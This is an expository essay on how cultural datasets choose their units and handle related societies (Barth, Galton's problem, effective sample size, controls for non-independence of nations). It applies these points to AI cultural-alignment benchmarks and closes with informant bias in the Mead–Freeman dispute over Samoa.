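In *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries*, the Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth (1969) focuses on the boundary of a group rather than the customs inside it. He treats an ethnic group as a category that people apply to themselves and that others apply to them. A shared culture is then a result of belonging to the group rather than the criterion for membership. People treat a few differences, such as dress or the shape of a house, as signs of membership, and may ignore others that look larger to an outsider.

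Ethnic groups can keep up a boundary while individuals cross it. In Darfur, western Sudan, some Fur farmers took up nomadic herding and became Baggara, yet the distinction between Fur and Baggara remained.

Barth's case of the Pathans, who live in what is now Pakistan and Afghanistan, illustrates the difference between norms and practices. Pathans in the southern mountains told him that those of Swat, further north, were "no longer Pathan" because they behaved so badly by Pathan standards. The Swat Pathans' political organisation did look more like that of their Panjabi neighbours. But after Barth described conditions in the north, the southerners grudgingly agreed that the Swat Pathans were Pathans too, and that they themselves might act the same way there. The two groups might well be classed together if coded by the standards they used to judge each other, even though their practices would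 separate them.

Barth argues that anyone who claims an identity also claims to be judged by its standards. This makes self-identification especially useful for a dataset of norms. But groups that identify separately may differ in little besides their names, and members of the same group may have very different customs, so a researcher has to measure agreement within the group separately.

### The units that databases use

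Each of the large databases has settled the question with a rule of its own, and each rule has a cost.

| Database | Unit | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnographic Atlas | A named society | Differences among its subgroups |
| Standard Cross-Cultural Sample | One community at one date | Other communities and later change |
| Seshat | A polity in a fixed region, over a period | Variety among the polity's people |
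| Database of Religious History | A religious group, place or text | A common scale for comparison |

The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample ties each society to a community and a date, so users know whom a code is supposed to describe. Slingerland and colleagues found two entries for the area of modern Vietnam: the Vietnamese, based on ethnography from the 1930s, and the Rade, a highland people, based on ethnography from the 1960s. Both are coded as having no high god. The definition requires a god who created the world, which may explain the code for the Buddhist Vietnamese. These entries cannot show how religion in the area changed over the centuries, or how Christians there differed from Buddhists.

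Pulotu, the database on Pacific religion, uses a stricter definition, under which members of a culture must live in similar surroundings, speak mutually intelligible languages and have fairly uniform supernatural beliefs. This makes it easier to defend giving each culture a single code. But because the definition requires religious agreement, researchers can't use the database to find out how much people within a culture disagreed about religion.

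Seshat's researchers start with a fixed region, such as the Middle Yellow River Valley in China, and code the polities there in intervals of 50 to several hundred years. This works well for taxation or weapons, since a government usually has one army and one administration. Slingerland and colleagues point out that it works poorly for religion. Over 200 years, such a region may have dozens of competing sects and temples, and a code for the polity will mostly reflect the official cult.

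The Database of Religious History lets the specialist who writes an entry choose its unit, which can be a religious group, a place such as a temple, or a text. Every entry has dates and a map. The specialist can also mark an answer as applying to elites, religious specialists or the general population. Entries may overlap, so scholars who disagree about where a group begins and ends can each write one. A search for the apostle Paul brings up five entries with different names, maps and dates. In July 2022, the database had 34 entries for the area of modern Vietnam, from 700 BCE to the present, compared with two in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample.

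This freedom makes comparison harder. One entry, "Mediterranean Religion", covers the Roman Empire at its greatest extent over a thousand years, while another covers the Oneida Community, a religious commune in nineteenth-century America. Watts and colleagues consider such differences of scale a serious flaw. Slingerland and colleagues reply that users can leave out entries above a certain size, and that the editors now encourage small units, which users can combine. For example, someone interested in Buddhism under the Tang dynasty could combine the entries on individual sects and see whether "Tang Buddhism" is a useful category.

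The reply deals with scale but not weighting. If specialists have written five entries on a small, well-documented sect and one on a popular movement, a simple average will mostly describe the sect. Overlapping entries also share people and history, so they are not independent cases.

### The country in AI datasets

Most of the AI datasets described earlier, including GlobalOpinionQA and NormAd, use the country as their unit. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) lists nationality, ethnicity, language and values as the proxies that AI researchers commonly use for culture, usually without explaining why the proxy fits.

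*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 tests of how language models handle culture and describes six recurring faults. A table in the paper marks which tests have which fault, though it has 21 rows, one more than the number of tests given in the text.

| Fault | Tests marked |
|---|---|
| Material from online platforms with mostly Western, urban users | 20 |
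| A few annotators treated as representing a group | 16 |
| Moral judgement reduced to survey scales or yes/no answers | 7 |
| Countries treated as cultures | 6 |
| Majority answers treated as a consensus | 6 |
| Norms and situations stripped of their context | 4 |

These counts can't be used to estimate how common each fault is in the field, because AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the tests by hand and say the sample is not representative. Several of the tests measure stereotypes about race or gender and don't need a country label. The marks are also debatable. NormAd has no mark for treating countries as cultures, although it assigns its norms by country. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise BBQ, a stereotype test, in the text for ignoring social history, but leave that cell blank in the table.

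AlKhamissi and colleagues report that SeaExam, a test on Southeast Asia, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. LLM-GLOBE, based on a survey of cultural values, uses Arabic to represent "Middle Eastern culture", which leaves out Arabic speakers who live elsewhere. SeaExam's unit is larger than a country and LLM-GLOBE's is based on language, so dropping the country as the unit does not by itself solve the problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the country as one layer alongside local, diasporic and transnational groups.

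### What a national figure hides

Suppose two groups make up 60% and 40% of a country's population. In the larger group, 90% of people approve of a practice, and in the smaller group 10% do. The national figure is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58%. That figure is correct for the country, but neither group's approval rate is close to it.

A model that gives "approve" a probability of 58% gets a perfect score of 1 on GlobalOpinionQA's similarity measure. Compared with the larger group alone, it would score about 0.68, and with the smaller group about 0.55. It would also suit individual users poorly. If it picked its answer at random with those probabilities, it would agree with a randomly chosen resident only 51% of the time. A model that always answered "approve" would agree with 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one.

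A country in which both groups were split 58 to 42 would have the same national figure. A model can fairly say that opinion there is split, but for the other country it would be more accurate to say that most members of one group accept the practice and most members of the other do not.

National averages can also mislead developers about which people hold a view. Pollet, Tybur and colleagues, in *What Can Cross-cultural Correlations Teach Us About Human Nature?*, call this the ecological fallacy and illustrate it with a study from 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had probably settled in states where other residents were more literate. Similarly, approval of a practice could be higher in countries with more Catholics even if Catholics approve of it no more than their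 neighbours do.

### How much countries differ

The cultural fixation index measures how far groups differ compared with the total variation among their members. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues introduced it in 2020 by adapting a statistic from population genetics to the World Values Survey. They treated each question as a gene and each answer as a variant of it. For one question, let *H* be the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. If *Hₜ* is that chance in the whole population and *Hₛ* is its average within the groups, then

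index = (*Hₜ* − *Hₛ*) / *Hₜ*.

The index runs from 0, when every group has the same distribution of answers, to 1, when everyone within a group agrees and the groups differ. In the divided country, *Hₜ* is 2 × 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.49, and *Hₛ* is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, so the index is about 0.63. In the country where both groups split 58 to 42, it is 0. Researchers average over many questions to compare whole sets of values.

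Real countries overlap far more than the two groups in this example. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), by Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman, combined 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries. So a developer can't infer much about a person's values from where they live.

Other evidence gives more support to treating countries as cultural units. In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (2012), Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede grouped about 300 regions of 28 countries by their average values, and most regions clustered with others from the same country. The two results can both be true because averaging removes the differences among individuals. If 60% of people approved of something in every region of one country and 50% in every region of its neighbour, the regions would sort perfectly by country, but with equal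 populations the fixation index would be only about 0.01. In this case, a researcher could rely on the border to compare national averages, but not to predict what an individual user thinks.

Countries are also a practical unit because large surveys already sample by country and developers can look up the results. States give their residents something in common by running schools, passing laws on marriage and inheritance, and often favouring one language. For a question about what the law allows, the country is usually the right unit, even if its residents disagree with the law.

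Some critics argue that grouping people by nation or language assumes that all members of a culture share a fixed essence. *A Limited Defense of Demographic Cultures* (2021) answers that researchers can classify people this way without assuming that, and that the features that make a group useful in explanations need not be the ones that define it. This is a fair reply, but the paper leaves open the harder problem for an AI dataset, which is how much variation a group can contain before comparison stops making sense.

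### Language, religion, region and self-description

Religion is the alternative with the most direct evidence. In *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (2021), Cindel White, Muthukrishna and Ara Norenzayan applied the fixation index to more than 240,000 survey respondents in 88 countries. People with the same religion and a similar level of commitment had more similar values, both within countries and across borders, even when the researchers left out questions about religion. Country was still the stronger predictor. This supports using religion alongside country, especially for topics such as burial or diet, but not in place of it.

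Language is convenient because a chatbot can detect it, but it is a weak guide to values where one language spans many countries, as Arabic, English and Spanish do. Moerman's study of the Lue shows that even a small language may not have clear boundaries. People also write to chatbots in languages they do not speak at home. A developer who assumes that every message in English comes from an American or a Briton will misjudge many users in India and Nigeria.

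Dividing a country into regions can reveal differences that the national average hides, but it soon makes the samples small. Indonesia had 34 provinces in 2018, so the World Values Survey's 3,200 respondents there would average about 94 per province. In a simple random sample of that size, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Many apparent differences between provinces would be noise, and dividing each province by religion would make the estimates even less precise.

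Self-description comes closest to what Moerman and Barth recommend. It lets people name groups that survey designers may not have thought of, but the names they give depend on who is asking. Moerman notes that the signs that mark someone as Lue in one district look like mere regional peculiarities to Thai people from Chiengmai. The same villager might reasonably answer "Lue" to a neighbour and "Thai" to a foreigner. Survey designers therefore need to allow several answers and record how they asked the question.

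A developer doesn't have to settle on one unit in advance if the dataset keeps individual answers along with each person's country, region, language, religion and self-description. The developer can then calculate the fixation index for each way of grouping people, question by question, and see which divisions matter. PRISM allows this analysis because it keeps records of individuals, though its national samples are small. NormAd attributes each rule to a whole country, and a rule labelled that way can't be divided up afterwards. With such a dataset, someone has to go back to the source to find out which people the rule describes.

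Because culture shows new detail at every scale, Orlowski and colleagues conclude that developers should define the context in which people will use a model before they collect data for it. For example, a model that helps nurses in one city talk to patients about death needs to cover that city's religious communities and languages, and a national average adds little. A general chatbot has no such limits, so its developers will need to start with national data, but the model should stop relying on that data when a user mentions a more relevant group.

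## Galton's problem: why related societies are not separate cases

Choosing a unit determines whom each row of a table describes, but the rows may still not be independent evidence. If twenty neighbouring societies share a custom, each may have developed it separately, or all twenty may have inherited it from one ancestral society. All twenty count when measuring how widespread the custom is, but they may provide only one case for studying what causes it. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

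### Tylor's count and Galton's question

In 1889, Edward Tylor's *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* compared the marriage customs of about 350 peoples. Tylor looked for what he called adhesions, customs that occur together more often than chance would explain. Just over thirty of the peoples named a parent after a child, as when the Bechuana of southern Africa called the missionary Moffat "Ra-Mary", father of Mary. In 22 of these cases the husband also lived with his wife's family, compared with 11 expected by chance. In 14 he also had to avoid his wife's relatives, compared with 4 expected by chance. Tylor wanted to infer from such figures that customs depend on causes that act on all of mankind.

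The statistician Francis Galton, in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, asked how far the customs of these peoples were independent. Some peoples might have taken them from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". He also suggested looking at where the customs fell on a map. His argument has five steps:

1. To judge whether 22 is surprisingly far above 11, a researcher has to know how far chance alone can move the count. The usual calculation treats every people as a separate trial.
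2. Peoples inherit customs from their ancestors and borrow them from their neighbours.
3. Two customs that one ancestral people happened to have can therefore pass together to many descendants, so that a single coincidence fills many rows.
4. Chance can then move the count much further than the usual calculation allows.
5. An excess of coincidences is therefore weaker evidence of a connection between the customs than it appears to be.

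Shared ancestry can make a coincidence far more likely. Suppose exactly 33 peoples name parents after children, and that in a third of all peoples, couples live with the wife's family. We would then expect 11 of the 33 to follow that rule by chance. If the 33 are separate cases, 22 or more would follow it by chance less than 0.01% of the time. Now suppose the 33 form three groups of 11, each descended from one ancestral society, and every people has kept its ancestor's rule about where couples live. The number can then only be 0, 11, 22 or 33, and it would be 22 or more by chance about 26% of the time.

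The two customs may be connected even if Galton's argument is right. A defender of Tylor could say that descendants are free to drop a custom, so if they keep two together for centuries, the two probably suit each other. This is a good reply for customs that change quickly, because every branch of the family has had many chances to separate them, but a weak one for customs that hardly change. To judge whether it holds, a researcher needs to know how often the customs changed, which can't be learned from a plain count of societies.

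Borrowing between societies causes the same problem as shared descent. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* takes its title from a correlation between the number of languages in a country and its fatal road accidents. Two unconnected traits are much more likely to show a strong correlation if both spread from neighbour to neighbour than if each changes at random.

### How many cases a table contains

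A simple formula gives the size of the loss when societies come in families of equal size:

*nₑ* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Here *n* is the number of societies, *m* is the number in each family, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two societies in the same family on the variable being studied. ρ is 0 if societies in the same family are no more alike than societies from different families, and 1 if they are identical. The effective sample size, *nₑ*, is the number of independent societies that would give an equally precise estimate of an average.

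The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each society's value has variance σ², the average of *n* independent societies has variance σ²/*n*. Relatives tend to depart from the average in the same direction, so their departures don't cancel out. Each society has *m* − 1 relatives, and each adds ρ to the factor multiplying σ²/*n*, which raises the variance to σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Setting this equal to σ²/*nₑ* and solving for *nₑ* gives the formula.

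For 60 societies in 6 families of 10, with ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The effective sample size is 60/5.5, or about 11. If half of the 60 societies have a custom, the margin of error on that share is about 30 percentage points, compared with about 13 if the societies were independent.

Adding more societies from the same families barely increases the effective sample size. If a team coded 100 members of each family instead of 10, it would have to read about 540 more societies, and its effective sample size would rise from 10.9 to 11.9. Adding ten societies from a seventh family to the original sample would raise it to 12.7.

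The formula applies to averages. For a correlation between two variables that have no real connection, the product of their ρ values roughly replaces ρ. If both values are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and the 60 societies count as about 18 independent ones. If related societies resemble each other on only one of the variables, the product is 0 and relatedness does not inflate the correlation. A table's effective sample size therefore depends on which variables are used and how they are analysed.

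A correspondent whose message the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) published on his blog gives the extreme example of a sample containing every country in Europe and Africa. It would have many rows and many highly significant correlations, but "for all practical purposes" only two cases. The correspondent also asks why nobody counts American states as nations, since Massachusetts and Alabama may differ as much as Germany and Norway. Counting states separately would add many rows to a dataset but comparatively little information.

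### Choosing societies that are far apart

The oldest remedy is to pick societies that are only distantly related. If the sample has one society per family, *m* is 1 and so is the denominator in the formula. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample uses this approach. Murdock sorted the roughly 1,200 peoples of the Ethnographic Atlas into about 200 provinces, and he and White chose one well-documented society from nearly every province.

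This leaves out about 1,000 societies that anthropologists had already coded. It also doesn't remove relatedness altogether, because the provinces are related to one another. The sample includes the Romans, the Irish, the Russians and the Armenians, who all spoke Indo-European languages. Murdock and White found patches of three to ten similar societies in the sample, depending on the variable.

Later tests support this. *The global geography of human subsistence* reports that the sample still shows the effects of common descent on many variables, including how people get their food. According to *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory*, researchers who ignore relatedness in such samples more often both find connections that don't exist and miss real ones.

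Spreading out a sample is even harder with nations, because fewer than 200 are large enough to survey and many share a language or a former ruler. Some researchers instead average countries within each world region. *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress* points out that this leaves only 6 to 10 data points, too few for a reliable correlation.

### Family trees

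Phylogenetic methods, which anthropologists borrowed from evolutionary biology, keep all the societies and use their family tree. *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory* applies these methods to one of the customs Tylor studied. Archaeologists can measure the floors of ancient houses but can't see who lived with whose parents, so they want to know whether houses become larger when couples live with the wife's family.

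A researcher uses a tree of languages to represent the history of the peoples who speak them, and places each living society's house size and residence rule at the tip of its branch. A statistical model uses these to estimate where on the tree each trait changed. The researcher then tests whether houses tended to get larger on the branches where residence changed. Ten societies that inherited both traits from one ancestor count as one such event, while five societies on distant branches that each changed both traits count as five. The model also estimates how often traits change, which is missing from Tylor's count.

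The method's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the tree. Languages reflect descent fairly well, but people also adopt customs from neighbours who speak very different languages, as the Kayah adopted the institution of princes from the Shan. Researchers disagree about how much such borrowing distorts the results. For worldwide studies, there was also no reliable tree connecting the language families to one another, so *The global geography of human subsistence* gave each family its own baseline instead.

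### Regression with proximity matrices

For nations, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, combine descent and distance in one regression. The procedure works like this:

1. Record the latitude and longitude of each nation, from which the model can work out how far apart any two are.
2. Score how closely any two languages are related on a tree that joins all the language families at a single root. The score is near 1 if the languages separated recently and 0 if they meet only at the root.
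3. Turn the language scores into a linguistic proximity for each pair of nations, *w* = Σ Σ *pⱼ* *qₖ* *sⱼₖ*. Here *pⱼ* is the share of the first nation that speaks language *j*, *qₖ* is the share of the second that speaks language *k*, and *sⱼₖ* is the score for the two languages.
4. Fit a regression in which each nation has its own departure from the line, and nations that are close in space or language tend to depart in the same direction.
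5. Compare the slope with the one from an ordinary regression.

Suppose everyone in one nation speaks the same language. In another nation, 70% speak a related language with a similarity score of 0.8, and the rest speak unrelated languages. The linguistic proximity between the two nations is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56.

In an online tutorial, Claessens tries this on simulated data for 36 rich countries. With strong spatial dependence, the slope falls from 0.55 to 0.32 once the model accounts for location, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.74. With strong dependence through language, the slope falls from 0.38 to 0.30, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.63. This second slope fell by only a fifth and its interval only just reaches zero, so Claessens's conclusion that the relationship goes away is too strong. The analysis mostly shows that data from 36 related countries can't settle the question.

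Claessens and colleagues also reviewed the 50 most cited cross-national articles on cultural values and the 50 most cited on economic development. Only four of the values articles (8%) controlled for non-independence at least once, compared with 42% of the economic development articles. Recent articles were no more likely to do so than older ones.

Those who do control for it often give each region its own baseline, so that they compare countries only within regions. In *Mind the level*, Kuppens and Pollet (2014) did this with a published finding that older countries score higher on environmental performance. The coefficient fell from 0.039 to 0.018 and was no longer statistically significant. Three different ways of dividing the world into regions gave much the same result.

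To find out how well such controls work, Claessens and colleagues simulated two variables for 236 nations. The variables had no causal connection, but each followed geography or language to a chosen degree. An analysis with a 5% error rate should find a false relationship in about 5 of 100 datasets. With strong dependence in both variables, the rates were much higher:

| Control | Spatial dependence | Dependence through language |
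|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% |
| A baseline for each language family | Over 50% | 32% |
| A baseline for each continent | 35% | Little change |
| Average of the predictor within 2,000 km | 6% | Little change |
| Covariance by location | 23% | False positives remain |
| Covariance by linguistic proximity | False positives remain | Eliminated |

Continent baselines fail because countries on the same continent still resemble their neighbours, and because languages cross continents. Averaging within 2,000 km removes the false positives caused by spatial dependence, but makes real relationships harder to detect. Modelling covariance by location keeps more of the power to detect real relationships, but still gives a false positive almost one time in four.

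The researchers also reanalysed 12 published correlations with the new controls, and six became compatible with no association. Controlling for location did this to four of the six economic correlations, and controlling for language did it to two of the six on values. The researchers had chosen correlations they could reproduce from public data, mostly in their simplest form, without other control variables. The results therefore don't refute the original articles, some of which contain further tests, and 12 correlations are too few to estimate how much of the literature would fail the same checks.

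### When a control makes things worse

*Non-Independence of Nations (2025)*, a reply in *Cross-Cultural Research* (in print 2026), warns against controlling for non-independence by default. It separates three situations that need different treatment: an outside factor may affect both variables, common descent or borrowing may itself be that factor, or relatedness may only distort the estimate of uncertainty. In simulations, the controls could remove bias, improve precision, have no effect, reduce precision or introduce bias.

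Controlling for a variable can add bias as well as remove it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether schooling makes people more trusting. Common history explains 80% of the differences in schooling between countries and affects trust only through schooling. The other 20% comes from recent wars, which close schools and also make people less trusting, and the researcher has no data on wars. A regression of trust on schooling alone gives a somewhat biased slope. Controlling for common history makes that bias five times as large, because the only differences in schooling left to analyse are those caused by war.

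So a researcher has to set out the causal model, meaning which factors affect which, before choosing the controls. This is sound advice, but it requires knowledge that cross-national researchers often lack. In the example, the control does harm only because common history has no other route to trust. If common history also shaped trust through religion or law, leaving out the control would itself cause bias.

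The simulations by Claessens and colleagues have a related limit: they generated data from the same kinds of proximity that the best models then used as controls, which gave those models an advantage. In *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, they reply that the common methods fail whether or not anyone has a better one. That is right, and it is a safer conclusion than that their best models work. A finding that holds under several plausible controls deserves more trust than one that depends on a single model, but the table above does not guarantee that controlling for linguistic proximity will remove non-independence from real data, where trade, migration and empire also connect countries.

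### Scores for a single country

How much of this matters for an AI dataset depends on how the dataset is used. The anthropological studies did not test AI datasets, so the consequences below are inferences from the statistics, checked against published AI results where possible.

Galton's problem hardly affects reports of how well a model matches one named country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models (2023)* uses ten survey questions to place countries on a two-dimensional map of cultural values, then measures how far a model's answers fall from each country's point. A model that is far from Jordan's point is far from it whether or not Jordan's neighbours give similar answers. The precision of the result depends on the respondents in Jordan and on the model's answers, not on the number of other countries in the table.

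The same problem arises when someone averages scores across countries. Suppose a model scores 0.8 in each of ten western European countries and 0.5 in each of two African ones. Its average over the 12 countries is 0.75, but its average over the two regions is 0.65. Both are correct, but the first gives each country equal weight and the second gives each region equal weight. A third average, weighted by population, would come closest to the experience of a typical person. A developer who reports a headline score should say which average it is.

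Counting wins between models needs the same care. If two models are equally good, one of them will win at least 15 of 20 independent comparisons only about 2% of the time. If the 20 countries are four families of five whose members always favour the same model, this becomes three wins out of four, which happens about 31% of the time. *Multilingual != Multicultural (2025)* compares successive OpenAI models on nine populations with many English speakers, among them Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Alignment rose at every step for all of them except New Zealand. These eight rises could all come from one change in the models, so they are not eight confirmations that newer models understand more cultures. (Models that answer in place of people can be near-copies of one another too.)

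### Correlations between alignment and national traits

The risk is much greater when researchers use countries as data points to explain why a model matches some better than others. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each. For each of 65 nations, they calculated how closely the model's average answers followed the national averages over 262 variables. This similarity tended to fall as a nation's cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations for which that distance was available.

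If the 49 nations were independent, the 95% interval for this correlation would run from about −0.52 to −0.82. If they provide only as much information as 11 independent nations, it runs from about −0.17 to −0.92. The interval excludes zero as long as the effective sample size is at least nine. Seven families of seven nations, with a ρ of 0.8 on both variables, would have an effective sample size of about ten. On these assumptions, relatedness probably didn't create the pattern, but it makes the strength of the correlation much less certain.

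The correlation is harder to interpret because both variables come from the same survey. Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the cultural distances from World Values Survey answers, using the fixation index described earlier. If GPT answered exactly as Americans do, similarity to GPT would be similarity to Americans, and a strong negative correlation with distance from the United States would follow almost automatically. The −0.70 is therefore best read as another way of stating that GPT's answers are close to American ones, and it does little to explain why.

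To address dependence, Atari and colleagues ran a second model that allowed for geography with separate baselines, which is more than most cross-national studies of values do. The relationship remained strong, with a coefficient of −0.90 and a standard error of 0.16. But in simulations by Claessens and colleagues, baselines for continents left many false positives from spatial dependence and did little about shared ancestry, which is the greater concern here. In one analysis in *Which Humans?*, the populations closest to GPT were the United States and Uruguay, followed by Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Six of these ten mainly speak English, and those six lie on three continents. Two of them, Great Britain and Northern Ireland, belong to the same state.

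Atari and colleagues also report that similarity to GPT correlates at 0.85 with both the Human Development Index and the logarithm of income per person, and at 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. They report no adjustment of these figures for relatedness. They think the pattern most likely arises because people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies wrote most of the training text. This is plausible, but the correlations can't separate it from other explanations, because rich countries also tend to be more connected, to be near other rich countries and to share languages and institutions with them. *Parasites and politics* calls this covariation and treats it as a problem alongside proximity and common descent. Internet use seems the closest of the three measures to the supply of text, but it has the weakest correlation. However, it counts users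 and not what they write.

Applying Claessens's proximity models to these data would be a natural next step. They would probably widen the intervals and leave the basic description unchanged, but they couldn't separate the effects of income and internet use if the two nearly always go together. Comparing countries where such factors don't go together would help more. For instance, Nigeria and Kenya have many English speakers but low incomes, while Japan has high incomes and a language unrelated to English. A direct test would be to change the mix of training text and see which countries' answers the model's answers move towards.

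A single unusual country can influence a correlation as much as a whole family of related societies. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 20 countries and found very strong correlations between alignment and both national income and the amount of web content in the country's main language. The United States had an alignment score of 1.99, more than seven standard deviations above the mean of the other 19 countries. Germany was second, at 1.13.

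Suppose the United States stood equally far from the rest on web content, and the other 19 countries showed no relationship at all. The correlation over all 20 would still be about 0.74. Sukiennik and colleagues note that every other country is very low on both measures compared with the United States, but they still recommend making more training data available from other countries. That may well help, though the evidence for it would be much stronger if the relationship held among the other 19 countries. The correlation without the United States is therefore the first figure to check.

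### Unseen countries with familiar relatives

Developers often train a model on some countries and test it on others to see whether it has learned something general. If the test countries are closely related to countries in the training data, the model can do well by treating them as copies. Galton's problem therefore applies to the test too, because some of the "unseen" cultures may not be new to the model.

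*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) offers a recent example. Its dataset, CultureLens, has 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries and is based on the same Cultural Atlas that supplied NormAd. In the most difficult condition, the prompt names the country but gives a false norm. For example, one prompt states that people in Indonesia open gifts as soon as they receive them, when the documented norm is to wait. False norms lowered accuracy by 32 to 47 percentage points in three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. After further training on such cases, the models answered 85% to 93% of prompts with false norms correctly, and the gains extended to countries left out of the training.

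A random split would almost always put related countries in both the training and held-out data. CultureLens includes five countries that Arif and colleagues class as Anglophone: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. If a developer held out 15 of the 75 countries at random and Australia was among them, the chance that at least one of the other four remained in the training data would be over 99.9%. The chance would also be high for most countries with several close neighbours.

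There is some evidence that models can use these relationships. Arif and colleagues compared models' internal representations of 43 countries and found that countries with similar World Values Survey answers also tended to be close together inside the models. The correlations were 0.34, 0.28 and 0.52. They are based on 903 pairs of countries, but each country appears in 42 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent too. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion (2025)* reports surprisingly high alignment with Slovakia and Mongolia, and suggests that the model may have picked up their views from regional media or text in connected languages. That explanation is a guess, but such borrowing would make a held-out country easier to predict than it seems.

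Having related countries in the data may matter less for the CultureLens result than for an ordinary test of knowledge. The models could often already give the right norm, but abandoned it when the prompt contradicted it. Training may have taught them to check any stated norm against their existing information about the country, which could also help with countries that have no relatives in the data. The result is consistent with this explanation and with the models applying what they learned about related countries, and both may have contributed.

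A developer can check whether a model's score depends on training data from related societies by holding out whole families. The developer trains one model on a random selection of countries and another on the same number of countries but none from, say, Southeast Asia, then tests both on Southeast Asia. If the second model does much worse, part of the first model's score came from training on related countries. Repeating this with families defined by language and by religion would show which kind of relatedness helps. There are only a dozen or so large families to hold out, so the average result across them will be imprecise even if the dataset has thousands of items.

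A simpler check is to answer each test item with the norm of the nearest country in the training data. If this rule scores 80% and the trained model scores 82%, the model has shown little ability beyond copying a neighbour. Copying isn't always bad for users. A model that has no data on Slovak weddings may do reasonably well by relying on data about Czech ones. But where the two countries differ, it will give wrong advice to people in the smaller or less documented country. Test items on which a country differs from its nearest relative are therefore especially valuable, and a dataset's builders should report the score on them separately.

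A value dataset needs columns for location, languages and religion, as well as the country's name, before any of these checks can be run. A developer who can afford to survey one more country could also use these columns to see whether it would represent a new family or be the eleventh member of one already in the data.

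## Who speaks for a group: bias in informants, ethnographers and annotators

A table can cover largely unrelated societies and still misdescribe each of them, because its information about each society comes from a few members, usually through an outsider. The ethnographer may ask people in an unusual position, such as chiefs. Those people may not know the answer, may misremember it, or may prefer not to share it. The ethnographer may also miss or leave out part of what they say. In an AI dataset, annotators often take the informants' role and the developer takes the ethnographer's.

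These errors need different remedies. Asking more people helps if one of them has a bad memory, but not if they all have the same reason to keep quiet.

### Mead and Freeman on Samoa

All four errors come up in a long dispute over Samoa. The American anthropologist Margaret Mead worked there in 1925 and 1926, mostly on the small island of Ta'ū. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she described a society permissive about sex among adolescents. She had collected data on 25 girls and counted over 40% of them as sexually active. Derek Freeman, an anthropologist who had also done research in Samoa, published a book in 1983 arguing that she was wrong.

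Four years later, Freeman thought he had found out why. Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, who had travelled with Mead in 1926 and was now 86, said on film that she and her friend Fofoa had jokingly told Mead that they spent their nights with boys. Freeman concluded that Mead had believed the joke and based her account on it.

*The “Fateful Hoaxing” of Margaret Mead* (Shankman, 2013) examines the three interviews Freeman relied on. They fill more than 140 handwritten pages, and Freeman had published less than one page. In a part he left out, the interviewer asks Fa'apua'a whether Mead had asked the two women if they had sex with boys, and she answers "Absolutely not." In the second interview, she denies telling Mead that girls slept with many men before marriage.

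Fa'apua'a would also have been an odd person to ask about ordinary girls. She was 24, slightly older than Mead, and a chief had appointed her a taupou, or ceremonial virgin. No one has traced anything about sex in Mead's field notes to Fa'apua'a. Mead had other sources, including the girls themselves and a young schoolteacher who told her about men's experiences.

Fa'apua'a's memory of the 1920s was uneven. She said she had not heard of any elopements on Ta'ū at that time, although elopement was the most common form of marriage. She placed the joking on Ta'ū at one point and on the trip to Ofu, a different island, at another. She may also not have spoken openly. The interviewer was a high-ranking official and Fofoa's son, and he told her that Mead had written lies that insulted them all. A taupou could hardly have agreed in front of him that she had slept with boys. This makes her denials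 hard to interpret, which affects Shankman's case as well as Freeman's, because Shankman relies on them.

Freeman (2000) also pointed to Mead's own account of the trip, in which she wrote that living as a Samoan had allowed her to receive the girls' "whispered confidences". That suggests somebody confided in her, but not that what they told her was false. *Review of Freeman on Mead* (2010) considers Mead's factual mistakes to be Freeman's strongest evidence and the late interview his weakest.

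The historian Peter Hempenstall, in a comment published with Shankman's article, agrees that Freeman relied far too much on the interviews. But he doesn't think Shankman has shown there was no hoax. He points out that Unasa Leulu Va'a, who translated the first interview and conducted the other two, believed that Mead had been fooled, and that Unasa was best placed to judge Fa'apua'a's tone. Hempenstall later wrote a biography of Freeman. *The dude troll as anthropologist* (Anthrodendum, 2018) says the biography's attempt to excuse Freeman's conduct makes him look worse than Shankman's account did. But Freeman's character has little bearing on what girls did on Ta'ū in 1926.

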